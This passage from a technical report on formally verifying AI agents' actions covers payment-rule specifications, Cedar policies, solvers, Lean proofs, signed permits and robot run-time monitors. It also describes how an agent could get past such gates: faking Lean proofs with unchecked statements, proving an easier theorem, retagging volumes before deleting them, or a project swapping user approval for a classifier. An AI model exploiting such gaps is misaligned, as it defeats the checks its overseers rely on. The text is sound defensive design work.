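The simplest remedy is to put actions with doubtful labels in the stricter tier, as with unlisted actions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) supports this in principle, but warns that withholding permissions disrupts work and recommends strictness mainly for high-risk tools. In its sample of 60 records, a model and human labellers disagreed 20 times, and a review attributed 10 of those disagreements to human error. The corrections were concentrated on high-risk permissions. Disagreement between labellers is therefore a good reason to choose the stricter tier, even if the human chose the lenient one. This remedy doesn't help when every labeller is confident but wrong.

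Giving the tool's owner a veto would help with some of those cases. The owner could move an operation into the proof tier but never out of it, so the company would benefit from the owner's knowledge without having to trust the owner's lenient labels. An owner worried about liability might send every operation to the proof tier, but customers would notice at once and complain.

Companies can go further by not letting people classify actions they benefit from. For example, the finance department could set the tier for payments instead of the team whose targets depend on how many invoices the assistant processes. The software must enforce that separation. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule in a company's managed settings blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and nobody can override the rule. But Anthropic warns that an individual programmer's "allow" entry can override one of the company's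 softer blocking rules. An outsider may also have some influence over who approves actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's own settings request auto mode, Claude Code ignores the request but starts in its built-in default mode instead of the user's chosen one. That default has been auto mode since version 2.1.283, so a downloaded project can replace its user's approval with the classifier unless the user sets the mode at launch.

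An outside auditor can look for misses that all the insiders have an interest in overlooking, but random sampling takes a lot of work. In the illustrative calculation, 9 of the 9,433 unflagged calls are missed actions, and an auditor would have to examine about 2,700 calls for a 95% chance of finding even one. She can measure the miss rate with less work by planting known dangerous calls in a test copy of the system. For payments, she can also check the bank statement. Every debit above the agreed limit should match a recorded proof, and any that doesn't is a missed classification, an emergency override or a payment that bypassed the gate.

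## Writing the property to be proved

The office assistant's proof that a payment is safe shows only that the payment satisfies a written specification in a world model built from the company's records. Somebody therefore has to translate the company's intentions into conditions that a program can check, and the translation loses some of their meaning.

### From "pay only genuine invoices" to a rule

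Suppose the finance director writes "pay only genuine invoices". She presumably means that the company ordered something, the supplier delivered it, and the invoice asks for the agreed price. The payment request contains only an account number, an amount and an invoice number, though the gate can look up other records. The builder can replace each part of her meaning with a comparison between records:

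| Part | Checkable condition | What it no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account number matches the supplier register | Whether the register is right, and whether the supplier is honest |
| Amount | The payment equals the invoice total and is no more than the unpaid part of the purchase order | Whether the price was fair |
| Purchase order | An open order exists, and someone other than the buyer has confirmed delivery | Whether the goods were any good, or the two employees colluded |
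| Time | The invoice is due and unpaid, and the supplier's account number has not changed for 30 days | Whether a change 31 days ago was fraudulent |

None of these conditions covers fraud. A consultant who bills for forty hours after working twenty can collect the full amount if a careless manager confirms the work. The third column lists what audits and other controls still have to catch, so the builder should keep it with the specification.

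The rule also errs in the other direction. Many companies don't raise a purchase order for electricity, so the gate would refuse a perfectly genuine electricity bill. The builder can add an exception, but exceptions are easy to get wrong. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets its finance managers make payments in business hours only. Somebody must also have approved the invoice, unless the manager is on the corporate network. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the intended rule is:

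manager ∧ business hours ∧ (approved ∨ network)

A natural way to write it is to add the exception as a separate rule:

(manager ∧ business hours ∧ approved) ∨ (manager ∧ network)

The second version lets a manager on the corporate network issue payments at three in the morning. The exception was supposed to lift only the approval requirement, but it also lifts the time limit.

### Requests, states and sequences

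The conditions in a specification can concern the request, the state of the world after the action, or the order of several actions. A rule on the request needs only the arguments of the tool call and a fixed list or limit:

pay(p, a) ⇒ p ∈ Approved ∧ 0 < a ≤ 20,000

In words, if the assistant asks to pay amount *a* to payee *p*, then *p* must be on the approved list and *a* must be positive and at most £20,000. This rule would allow the assistant to pay the same £14,000 invoice twice, because each request satisfies the rule by itself.

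A rule on the resulting state can prevent the double payment:

paid′(o) ≤ ordered(o), for every order *o*

Here paid′(*o*) is the total paid against order *o* after the action. The property is that the company never pays more against an order than the order is worth. If the order is for £14,000, a second full payment would raise the total to £28,000 and break the rule. To prove this, the verifier needs a world model that describes how a payment changes the total. If the accounts team also pays some invoices by hand and the model leaves those payments out, the proof will start from a total that is too low.

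A rule on sequences covers what has to happen first:

pay(i, n) ⇒ there is an m < n with approve(i, m) and no edit(i, k) for m < k < n

In words, if the assistant pays invoice *i* at step *n*, somebody approved that invoice at an earlier step *m*, and nobody has edited it since. Dantas and colleagues give a similar example, that authentication must come before access to data. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Temporal logic was the formal basis of 13 of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed.

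A gate that checks one step at a time can still enforce the sequence rule if it records enough history. For example, it could store the approved version of each invoice and require the current version to match. This turns a rule about the past into a rule about the present state, but the gate has to keep its record when the assistant restarts.

A gate could satisfy all three of these rules by refusing every payment. But a gate that can only block actions can't enforce a requirement to act, such as "Pay every approved invoice by its due date."

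### How often models mistranslate a rule

Few companies employ anyone who writes such formulas, so a language model will probably draft them from English. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations were semantically correct, meaning that they both followed the rules of the formal language and captured the intended meaning. A verifier that checks an unsafe action against a mistranslated rule can report no violation.

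The two percentages come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The models had to translate descriptions of toy problems, such as stacking blocks or painting floor tiles, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which planning programs read. GPT-4o translated 24.8% correctly without special training, and the largest Gemma model translated 34.2% correctly after training on the task. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, so most of the solvable ones described the wrong problem.

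To judge correctness, Zuo and colleagues turned each translation and its reference answer into graphs of objects and facts. They added any goal facts that the problem implied but left unstated, then checked whether the objects could be matched so that the graphs were identical. This method accepts correct answers that are written differently from the reference. Many of the errors were less serious than the headline result suggests. The models often added object types that weren't in the supplied problem definition, and scores rose considerably when the test ignored this mistake.

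For the strongest models, those figures are now out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models samples of about 60 *Planetarium* problems and up to three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 scored 93.2%, or 98.3% when the prompt included a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% with and without the example. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 26.7% without the example and 41.7% with it.

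On problems involving durations or quantities, the automatic checks accepted at least 93% of the two stronger models' translations, but only 6.7% to 25.0% matched the reference answer. Comparison with the reference was stricter and could reject a valid translation that represented the problem differently, so the true error rate is unknown. Payment rules also involve times and quantities, so the near-perfect scores on block puzzles are weak evidence that a model can write payment rules correctly.

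Some intentions have no formal equivalent in the available vocabulary, and a good translator should report this. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six LLMs from 2025 on 90 informally worded goals, half of which could not be expressed in the PDDL model provided. The LLMs gave the right response in 92% to 96% of cases, but each wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. An earlier prompt, which lacked examples of why a goal might be inexpressible, produced many more such formulas. An LLM that translates "genuine" into "has an invoice number" would make the same mistake.

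The test closest to a payment gate gives much worse results. Zhou and colleagues asked models to translate English requirements into Cedar, a language for writing policies about who may do what. Each model had one attempt, and a policy counted as correct only if it passed every check for its scenario. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of 375 scenarios, but only 33.6% of its policies were correct. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. Many of the incorrect policies were only partly wrong, since the models' policies passed 71% to 73% of a scenario's checks on average.

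The automated system that wrote those checks also makes mistakes. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and tests it on 200 other cases, for which an ordinary program had compiled the correct policies. A single model writing Cedar directly matched the correct policy in 132 cases (66.0%), and the same model working within AutoCedar matched it in 178 (89.0%). The success rate depends on the cases and on how researchers judge them. In both studies, however, at least a third of the directly written policies were wrong, even though the requirements were worded more explicitly than most company documents. The builder can therefore start from a model's draft but can't use it as the specification.

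### Catching a wrong specification

The builder can first test the specification on actions that it must allow and actions that it must refuse. For the invoice rule, a correct £14,000 payment should pass. The same payment should fail if the builder changes any one detail, for example by altering a digit of the account number, adding a penny to the amount, marking the order as closed or submitting the same invoice for payment a second time.

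AutoCedar does this for whole sets of requests. If P is the set of requests that the policy allows, the test is:

F ⊆ P ⊆ C

F, the floor, contains every request that the policy must allow, and C, the ceiling, contains every request that it may allow. The policy's author may choose to allow or deny requests that are in C but outside F. Because a solver checks the sets symbolically, the test covers all possible requests instead of a sample. If the policy is too permissive or too strict, the solver can usually produce a request that shows the error. For the finance managers' rule, that request could be the payment at three in the morning.

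But the floor and ceiling can be wrong. AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 passed their own checks, but 19 differed from the correct policy. In 17 of the 19, the floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy refused. This is the dangerous kind of error, and further checking against the same floor would not have found it.

The builder should also check that the specification isn't trivially true, meaning that no action could violate it. Moon and Varshney's method checks for such specifications automatically. AutoCedar tests whether each small condition allows at least one request but not every request. This would catch a condition that allows any payment but miss one that depends on a field nobody fills in. For example, a rule that blocks "disputed" invoices works in a test but never blocks a real payment if the accounts team records disputes by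 email. The builder can find such conditions by running the specification on last year's payments and counting how many payments each condition would have stopped.

Someone who has seen the assistant's code may describe what it already does instead of what it should do, so Moon and Varshney's method keeps the source code from the models that write the specification. A company could also have two people formalise the same sentence separately, then use Cedar's analysis tools to search for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. Any such request exposes a formalisation mistake or an ambiguity in the original sentence. This comparison fails if the two people share a misunderstanding, as Citibank's three approvers did.

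Finally, the people who would bear the loss should review the specification, because they are likely to know which cases matter. For payments, that might be the finance director, and for the warehouse robot, it should include the people who work in the aisles. Reviewers don't need to read formulas. AutoCedar shows them each condition in plain English beside the sentence it came from, and asks whether a list of permitted cases is complete. For example, "Finance managers may approve invoices" leaves open whether anyone else may.

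The reviewer should see the vocabulary as well as the rules. Vatsa and colleagues describe a musician who lets her band members download an unreleased album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake. The assistant's specification would have the same flaw if it recorded that somebody is a budget holder but not which budget they hold.

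Another language model is a poor substitute for the human reviewer. Rosa and colleagues used a model to judge whether translations were faithful to the original description. In a small sample of 24 cases, it agreed with human judgement 13 times, which is close to chance, and it accepted three of the seven translations that the human reviewers considered unfaithful.

### Sound proofs from false records

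Even a correct specification can let a harmful action through if the records are wrong. Suppose a fraudster persuades the accounts department to replace a supplier's account number with his own, and the assistant pays that supplier's next invoice after the 30-day wait. The account number matches the register, the amount matches the invoice, and the order is open. The proof is sound, and the fraudster gets the money. What the proof establishes has the form:

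the records are correct ⇒ the payment goes to the supplier

If the records are false, this statement is still true, but nothing follows from it about where the money goes.

The cloud company Oracle describes a design in which a gate turns each proposed cloud operation into structured facts before checking it. One example rule forbids terminating a production server without an approved change request. Oracle notes that the gate's effectiveness depends on accurate facts. If somebody has labelled a production server "test" in the inventory, the gate will let an agent terminate it without a change request.

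Records can also be out of date. If a test server goes into production on Tuesday but the inventory is updated only on Fridays, the gate will read an outdated entry until Friday, even if it checks the inventory immediately before each action. The specification therefore needs to limit the time since somebody last confirmed the entry, as well as the time since the gate read it.

For each record that a proof relies on, a named person should confirm the facts and sign them digitally:

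| Record | Who signs | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account | A finance employee who has called the supplier on a number already on file | The account belongs to the supplier |
| Purchase order | The manager whose budget pays for it | The company wants these goods at this price |
| Delivery | The person who received the goods | The stated quantity arrived |
| Server inventory | The team that runs the server | Whether customers depend on it |

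Each signature should cover the fact, the date and an expiry date, and the gate should treat an expired entry as missing. The assistant must not hold any signing keys, because it could then supply the facts for its own proofs. For the same reason, the employee who requests a payment shouldn't also confirm the supplier's account.

These people belong to the trusted base, like Charlie, whose word about keys Bob's server accepted in Appel and Felten's example. A signature shows who confirmed a fact, but the signer may have been careless or deceived. If an entry turns out to be false, the company can find every payment whose proof relied on it and hold any it has not yet sent.

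## Proving payments and infrastructure commands safe

Suppose the company pays its European suppliers from an account with a daily cap of €10,000. The office assistant has already spent €9,200 today and requests another payment of €900. That would bring the total to €10,100, so the gate refuses. The gate has the exact request and account state, so it needs only one addition and one comparison. Computing whether one concrete request satisfies a rule is called policy evaluation, and a proof would add nothing to it.

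Product descriptions often blur the difference. Oracle, for instance, calls a check of this kind "formal policy verification", though it adds that the term doesn't mean a proof that the agent behaves correctly. Its design separates this check from offline analysis, which examines the rules themselves for conflicts and missing cases before anyone uses them.

A proof is useful when a single calculation can't cover every case. A script can take many paths, depending on the conditions it meets as it runs. The gate may have only a range for today's spending, such as €9,000 to €9,300, because the bank hasn't confirmed every payment. And no number of correct refusals can show that the gate and its rules will handle every future request correctly.

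### A policy language with a verified engine

Cedar, the policy language in Zhou and colleagues' tests, comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A Cedar rule for the daily cap would amount to this:

permit a payment when amount > 0 and spent today + amount ≤ 10,000

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one. The language has no loops, so every evaluation ends. Cedar also keeps no data between requests, so the gate must supply the €9,200 total each time, and a wrong total can lead to a wrong decision.

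Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, modelled the language in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved basic properties of the design. The engine that makes the real decisions is a separate program written in Rust, and its match with the model is tested, not proved. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the developers give both programs the same random inputs and compare the answers. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the component that checks policies for mistakes.

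Cutler and colleagues measured a median decision time of 4 to 5 microseconds for a document-sharing application and about 11 microseconds for a code-hosting one, with all data already in memory. A real gate would take longer because it would also have to look up the day's total.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between an agent and its tools that blocks every call unless a Cedar policy allows it. A policy can combine a customer's status, which comes from a login token the model can't alter, with the size of an order, which comes from the model's own tool call. A rule can limit the numbers the model supplies, but it can't ensure they are accurate. For example, it can cap refunds at $500 but can't establish that the customer returned anything.

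The service left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that the same layer could also detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. A detector can miss attacks, so anyone assessing the product should ask whether a promised guarantee applies to the Cedar rules or to the detector.

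### Searching for a counterexample

To prove a claim about every case, the builder can ask a constraint solver to find a case where the claim fails. A constraint solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. When today's spending is uncertain, the question for the €900 payment is whether any total satisfies both of these:

9,000 ≤ spent ≤ 9,300 and spent + 900 > 10,000

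The solver can return €9,200 as a counterexample, so the gate blocks the payment. For a payment of €700, no counterexample exists, because even a total of €9,300 plus €700 only reaches the cap. The solver then reports that the conditions are unsatisfiable, which proves that the payment is within the cap whatever the true total is. Running out of time without finding a counterexample doesn't prove this, because one may still exist.

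Cutler and colleagues restricted Cedar so that a solver can, in principle, always settle questions about its policies. For instance, when they translate a policy for the solver, they state the rules of group membership only for the users and teams it refers to, because stating them for every possible team could cause timeouts. By 2024, they had proved this translation correct on paper and were still working on the proof in Lean. Their analyses of example policies took 75.1 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough because they run when somebody edits a policy, not at each payment.

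AWS gives an example of an error that such an analysis can catch. A policy excludes limited-edition products from bulk discounts. Somebody adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The exclusion now covers fewer orders, so a customer who buys 73 limited-edition items gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the policy look stricter. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

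*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) puts a solver inside the gate. In its method, called executable proof-constrained actions, the agent states each action as a record with fixed fields. The gate translates the record into a formula, adds the current state and the safety rules, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether all of them can be true together. If they can, the action goes ahead. In one test case, a transfer service has a daily limit of 500, and the solver blocks the first transfer that would push the running total over it.

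Checking whether a payment can comply is weaker than searching for a counterexample, although the two give the same answer when every value is known. If today's spending lies between €9,000 and €9,300, Z3 could approve the €900 payment by choosing €9,000, even though the payment would break the limit at €9,300. When the state is uncertain, the gate should therefore check whether a violation is possible. The paper's proof for the transfer service also assumes that the running total never falls, but the transfer rule as printed doesn't require a positive amount. Unless another component rejects it, a request to transfer −400 would lower the total and allow more spending.

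The method made no errors on the transfer tests with five language models (a sixth produced no valid actions). This is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote both the rules and the attacks that break them, so any gate that enforces the rules correctly will score 100%. A simpler rule-based gate scored 50% with four of the five models, but it judged each transfer separately and so missed transfers that were split into smaller ones. Keeping a running total would have stopped those too, and would have required only one addition and one comparison.

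The reported latency of 0.44 milliseconds covers only the solver, while the 15 seconds reported for a competing language-model judge includes the time spent writing its answer. The paper describes the experiments as illustrative.

### Proofs that the agent writes

Solvers often work poorly on programs with loops and on plans of unlimited length. For these, the agent can write a proof in Lean, which the gate checks with Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies each step. The gate should write the theorem itself, for example that no run of this plan spends more than €10,000, and accept only the proof from the agent, which could otherwise prove an easier theorem.

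A Lean file can also compile without proving its theorem. *AXLE* (2026), which presents a cloud service for Lean, describes the main ways this happens. The file can contain "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. AXLE's verification tool rejects both and allows only three standard axioms. To save time, it doesn't defend against code that inserts unchecked statements directly into Lean's environment. Its developers rarely see such code in AI-generated proofs, but an agent under an attacker's control might try it. A payment gate should therefore use one of the stricter checkers the paper names, such as Comparator.

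The proof also needs facts, such as how much has been spent that day. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the software around the model adds each observed fact to the proof as an axiom, only after the tool call that produced it succeeds. The assistant's gate could likewise read the ledger and insert "spent today = 9,200" itself, so the assistant can't invent a lower figure.

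*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) extends this to whole plans. Each action has a precondition and a postcondition, and the state after one action must be the state before the next. However, the system checks the postcondition only after carrying out the action. That is too late for a payment, so the builder would have to prove in advance, within the world model, that the precondition guarantees the postcondition.

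*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) limits what must be trusted in such a proof to Lean's kernel, the definitions, and the stated assumptions about deployment. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to protect an agent's stored memory, also does not prove that its formal model matches the deployed system.

The supplier has to wait while the assistant looks for a proof and while the gate checks it. An action may be safe even if the assistant fails to find a proof. The builder therefore needs to measure how long the assistant takes and how often it succeeds on the company's own payments, because success rates in mathematics are a poor predictor of success rates on invoices.

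### Policy code with its own proof

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof to the policy instead of the individual action. A language model turns a request in English, such as a ban on emails to outsiders, into a Python function and a set of conditions the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous and tests the function on generated examples. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove that whenever the preconditions hold, the function's result satisfies the postconditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

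When the agent later proposes an action, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's text, and the function allows or blocks the action. The proof doesn't cover this extraction, so if the model reads €900 as €90, the function will approve the wrong amount. A payment gate can avoid this by taking the amount directly from the field in the tool call.

On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks that use planted instructions and corrupted memories, no attack succeeded against VeriGuard with any of the four models tested. None succeeded against a plain language model that judged compliance either, but VeriGuard let the agents finish more of their tasks (63.3% instead of 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example). When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark provides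 no evidence that the proofs stopped any attack.

On Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark of rules about what particular users may do on the web, VeriGuard's decisions were 95.1% to 97.2% accurate, so about 3% to 5% were wrong despite the proofs. Miculicich and colleagues call the run-time check lightweight but don't report its latency in the main text. Each decision will take far longer than a Cedar evaluation because it needs a language model to extract the arguments.

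The four methods leave different things to trust:

| Method | What the proof covers | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The design of the language | The production engine, the rules, the facts in each request |
| Constraint solver | Every case that fits the stated conditions | The solver, the translation into formulas, the conditions |
| Lean proof by the agent | The theorem that the gate wrote | Lean's kernel, the definitions, the facts added as axioms |
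| VeriGuard | The policy code, relative to its conditions | Nagini, the generated conditions, the extraction of arguments |

### The daily cap with concurrent requests

The assistant may work on several invoices at once, so two payment requests can reach the gate at the same moment. Let *s* be the amount committed today and C the cap of €10,000. For each request to pay *a* euros, the gate takes one step:

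if a > 0 and s + a ≤ C, increase s by a and approve; otherwise refuse

The gate holds a lock during this step, which makes all other requests wait until it finishes. We can now prove that *s* never exceeds C. At the start, *s* is €9,200, which is below the cap. Suppose *s* is at most C before some step. If the gate approves the request, *s* becomes *s* + *a*, which the gate has just checked is at most C. If it refuses, *s* stays the same. Either way, *s* is at most C after the step, and by induction after any number of steps.

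The lock makes concurrent requests run one at a time, and the argument holds for any order. If each approval leads to at most one payment, and that payment is no more than the approved amount, the money that leaves the account can't exceed the cap either.

Without the lock, each request reads the total in one step, then checks its copy and writes the new total in another. Suppose two requests for €500 arrive together. Both read €9,200 and compute €9,700, so the gate approves both. The day's payments reach €10,200, but the recorded total is €9,700 because the second write replaces the first. The proof fails at the claim that the gate has "just checked" the new total, because another request may have changed *s* after the first one read it.

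The steps of these two requests can interleave in six ways, and four of them break the cap. A test will miss the problem if one request happens to finish before the other starts, but a solver that searches all six orders will return one of the four failing orders as a counterexample.

Two copies of the gate with separate locks have the same flaw, so the lock has to protect the shared total. If the bank doesn't reply, the gate should keep the committed amount in *s* until there is confirmation that the payment failed. Otherwise the gate may approve another payment in its place, and the original may still go through.

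The proof in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* also uses induction over a sequence of steps, so it needs a mechanism that forces requests into a sequence. *LARK* (2026) deals with this problem for AI-written programs that run in parallel on graphics processors. It first requires a Lean proof that the parallel parts don't interfere with each other, and only then analyzes the program as if it ran in sequence. If the first proof fails, the system rejects the program.

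### A clean-up script for the cloud

Suppose the assistant proposes a script to tidy the company's cloud account. The script goes through 40 storage volumes and deletes each one that nobody has used for 30 days, unless it is tagged "production". If a database then fails a health check, the script opens a port (a numbered entry point for network traffic) to a range of addresses R so that a technician can connect. It reads R from a configuration file.

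The gate must establish that no run of the script deletes storage tagged as production or opens a port to the internet. Testing every run is hopeless, because 40 volumes that may or may not qualify for deletion give over a trillion combinations. A proof can instead follow one pass through the loop for an arbitrary volume *v*. The script reaches the delete command only if:

idle(v) ≥ 30 and tag(v) ≠ production

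A violation would also require tag(*v*) = production, which is a contradiction. Since *v* could be any volume, the proof covers the whole list, however long it is.

The port fails the check because the script doesn't limit R. The solver can set R to 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address, so the gate rejects the script and returns this counterexample. If the assistant adds a test that R lies within the company's private network, no counterexample remains and the gate can approve the script.

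A rule against deleting anything "tagged as production" would still let a script delete a live database that nobody has tagged. A safer rule allows deletion only when the tag is "test". A script could satisfy even that rule by changing a volume's tag from "production" to "test" and then deleting it, so the specification should refer to the tags as they were before the script started. A port can also become reachable through two changes that are each harmless alone, such as a permissive firewall rule and a new public address, so the world model has to include the whole network route.

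All this requires a script in a language the verifier can model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a much simpler check on 9,930 commands of the kind an agent types into a command line. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, and took a median of 2.55 milliseconds. But it checks only that the syntax is correct and that the program and its options exist, so a well-formed command that deletes the production database would pass.

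### Executing exactly what the gate checked

A proof applies only to the action and state that the gate examined, and even a small difference can matter. Althoubi tested ways for an agent to specify an edit to a file that had changed since the agent read it. When the text had moved by one line, edits that gave line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never changed the wrong place, provided the editing tool refused ambiguous matches. The clean-up script should likewise identify a volume by its permanent identifier, not by its position in a list.

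To make sure that nobody can substitute another action after the check, the gate can issue a signed, single-use permit:

1. The gate writes the request as one complete record, containing the action, all its arguments, the versions of the rules and facts it relied on, an expiry time and a unique serial number.
2. It checks this record and signs it with a key that the assistant can't access.
3. The executor, the component that holds the bank or cloud credential, verifies the signature and the expiry time, and confirms that the facts haven't changed.
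4. The executor marks the serial number as used and carries out the action from the fields in the permit, ignoring any other instructions from the assistant.

The signature reveals any altered detail, and the serial number reveals any reuse. Together they link approval to action for every tool, in the way European payment rules require for a payment's amount and payee.

The last two steps need a lock as well, or two copies of a permit could both pass before the executor marks either as used. If the connection to the bank fails, the executor can't tell whether the payment went through. It should retry under the same reference number, provided the bank treats repeated requests with that number as one payment.

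*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* ties the check to the action in another way. Its gate ignores the logic of any proof the agent supplies and builds the formula from the action's fields, so the agent can't prove one payment safe and request another. But the gate then does the proving, whereas in Necula's scheme the untrusted party supplies the proof.

A long script needs checking while it runs as well as before it starts, since somebody may tag a volume as production partway through. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proposes that the executor compare each run with the plan the gate approved. If the two diverge, the executor must halt, undo its changes or ask for help before it does anything irreversible. The paper proves that every completed run is then permissible. The proof takes only a few lines, because it assumes that the certifier never approves a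 forbidden plan and that the comparison catches every divergence that matters. These assumptions are a useful list of what the builder has to achieve, but the proof isn't evidence that any system has achieved it.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, focus more on accountability after the action. In their method, called proof-carrying output, an AI system returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof. Before acting on the answer, the company checks the proof and records a cryptographic commitment to the query, specification, answer, proof, checker version and time in a ledger that only accepts additions. An auditor can later confirm what the company checked and when. The paper demonstrates this for tax calculations, self-driving cars and online recommendations. But it doesn't cover whether the inputs are authentic or the specification is correct,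 so a payment based on a forged invoice could pass the check, and the ledger would show nothing wrong.

If the company rents its assistant from a supplier, it also has to know that the supplier actually runs the gate. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) addresses suppliers who skip or alter a check they claim to run. Its method lets a customer verify that the declared check ran for a particular response, without seeing the supplier's private code. The customer still has to judge whether the check is adequate.

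## Proving physical movements safe

The gate can hold a payment while a solver works, but the warehouse robot may already be moving when the gate has to allow or block its next movement. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 3 metres during a two-second proof search, and in that time the person stacking shelves may step into its path.

Movement is continuous, so a collision can happen between two sensor readings that both look safe. Measured distances also contain error, unlike ledger balances, and nobody can undo an injury. When the gate refuses a payment, the balance stays the same, but stopping a robot can be dangerous. A robot that halts in front of a fire exit blocks it, and one that loses power while lifting a pallet may drop it.

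The builder can solve the time problem by proving in advance that a simple condition rules out a collision. The gate then only has to check that condition against current measurements many times a second.

### How much room the robot needs

Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 3 m/s². It can stop in time if the measured clear distance *d* satisfies:

d > v·t + v²/(2b) + e

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time, *b* the braking deceleration and *e* the largest sensor error. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 0.3 m while reacting and 0.375 m while braking, a total of 0.675 m. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m, the robot needs 0.775 m of clear distance. The gate allows the move only if the clear distance exceeds this, and the robot must brake as soon as it no longer does.

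The proof has to cover every instant, including those between sensor readings. While the robot brakes, its distance to the obstacle shrinks at rate *v*. The distance the robot still needs to stop, *v*²/(2*b*), shrinks at the same rate, because its speed falls at rate *b*. The margin between the two distances therefore stays constant, so if it is positive when braking begins, it remains positive until the robot stops.

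On a wet floor, braking might fall to 1.5 m/s². The braking distance would double to 0.75 m, and the robot would need 1.15 m in total. A gate that still assumed a dry floor would admit the move at a measured distance of 0.8 m. The true distance could be 0.7 m, in which case the robot would hit the obstacle at about 1 m/s. The proof would be valid but would rely on a wrong world model. The gate should therefore assume the worst braking the floor might allow, or reduce the speed. At 1.1 m/s, the robot would need about 0.72 m on the wet floor.

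The formula also assumes that the obstacle doesn't move. The robot takes 0.7 seconds to stop on a dry floor and 1.2 seconds on a wet one, and a person can walk some way towards it in that time:

| Floor | Clear distance needed, person standing still | Person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.775 m | 1.825 m |
| Wet | 1.15 m | 2.95 m |

The 0.2 seconds must include the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation, any network delay and the time the brakes take to engage. Floor should count as clear only if the sensor can see it, because somebody may be standing just around the corner.

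### A backup that can still recover

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor therefore has to intervene while recovery is still possible, rather than wait for a rule to be broken.

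The Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier, does this with an unverified controller, a verified backup and a monitor. For the warehouse robot, the unverified controller could be the assistant together with its navigation software, and the backup could be a short program that brakes in a straight line. The monitor repeats the following steps:

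1. It receives the unverified controller's next command.
2. It predicts the robot's position and speed if the robot follows that command until the next check.
3. It calculates whether the backup could still stop the robot safely from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it switches to the backup.

Every approved command takes the robot from one recoverable state to another, and after a switch the backup keeps it in a recoverable state. By induction, a robot that starts in a recoverable state never reaches a state from which a collision is unavoidable. As with Moon and Varshney's verified gate, the argument doesn't depend on how the unverified part works, so the builder can replace the language model without repeating the proof.

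Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar system that overrides the human pilot of a fighter aircraft. In May 2016, a pilot training on the F-16 lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

An aircraft like this can't stop, so its backup has to be a manoeuvre that keeps it flying. Other fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a safe area, and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The F-16 system's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For instance, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.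 Warehouse staff might also switch off a robot that keeps stopping for no visible reason.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is the aviation standard for this approach. It is intended mainly for unmanned aircraft. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative for functions that developers can't certify by traditional methods, and sets requirements for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. A warehouse company could borrow its structure, but complying with it wouldn't show that the robot is safe.

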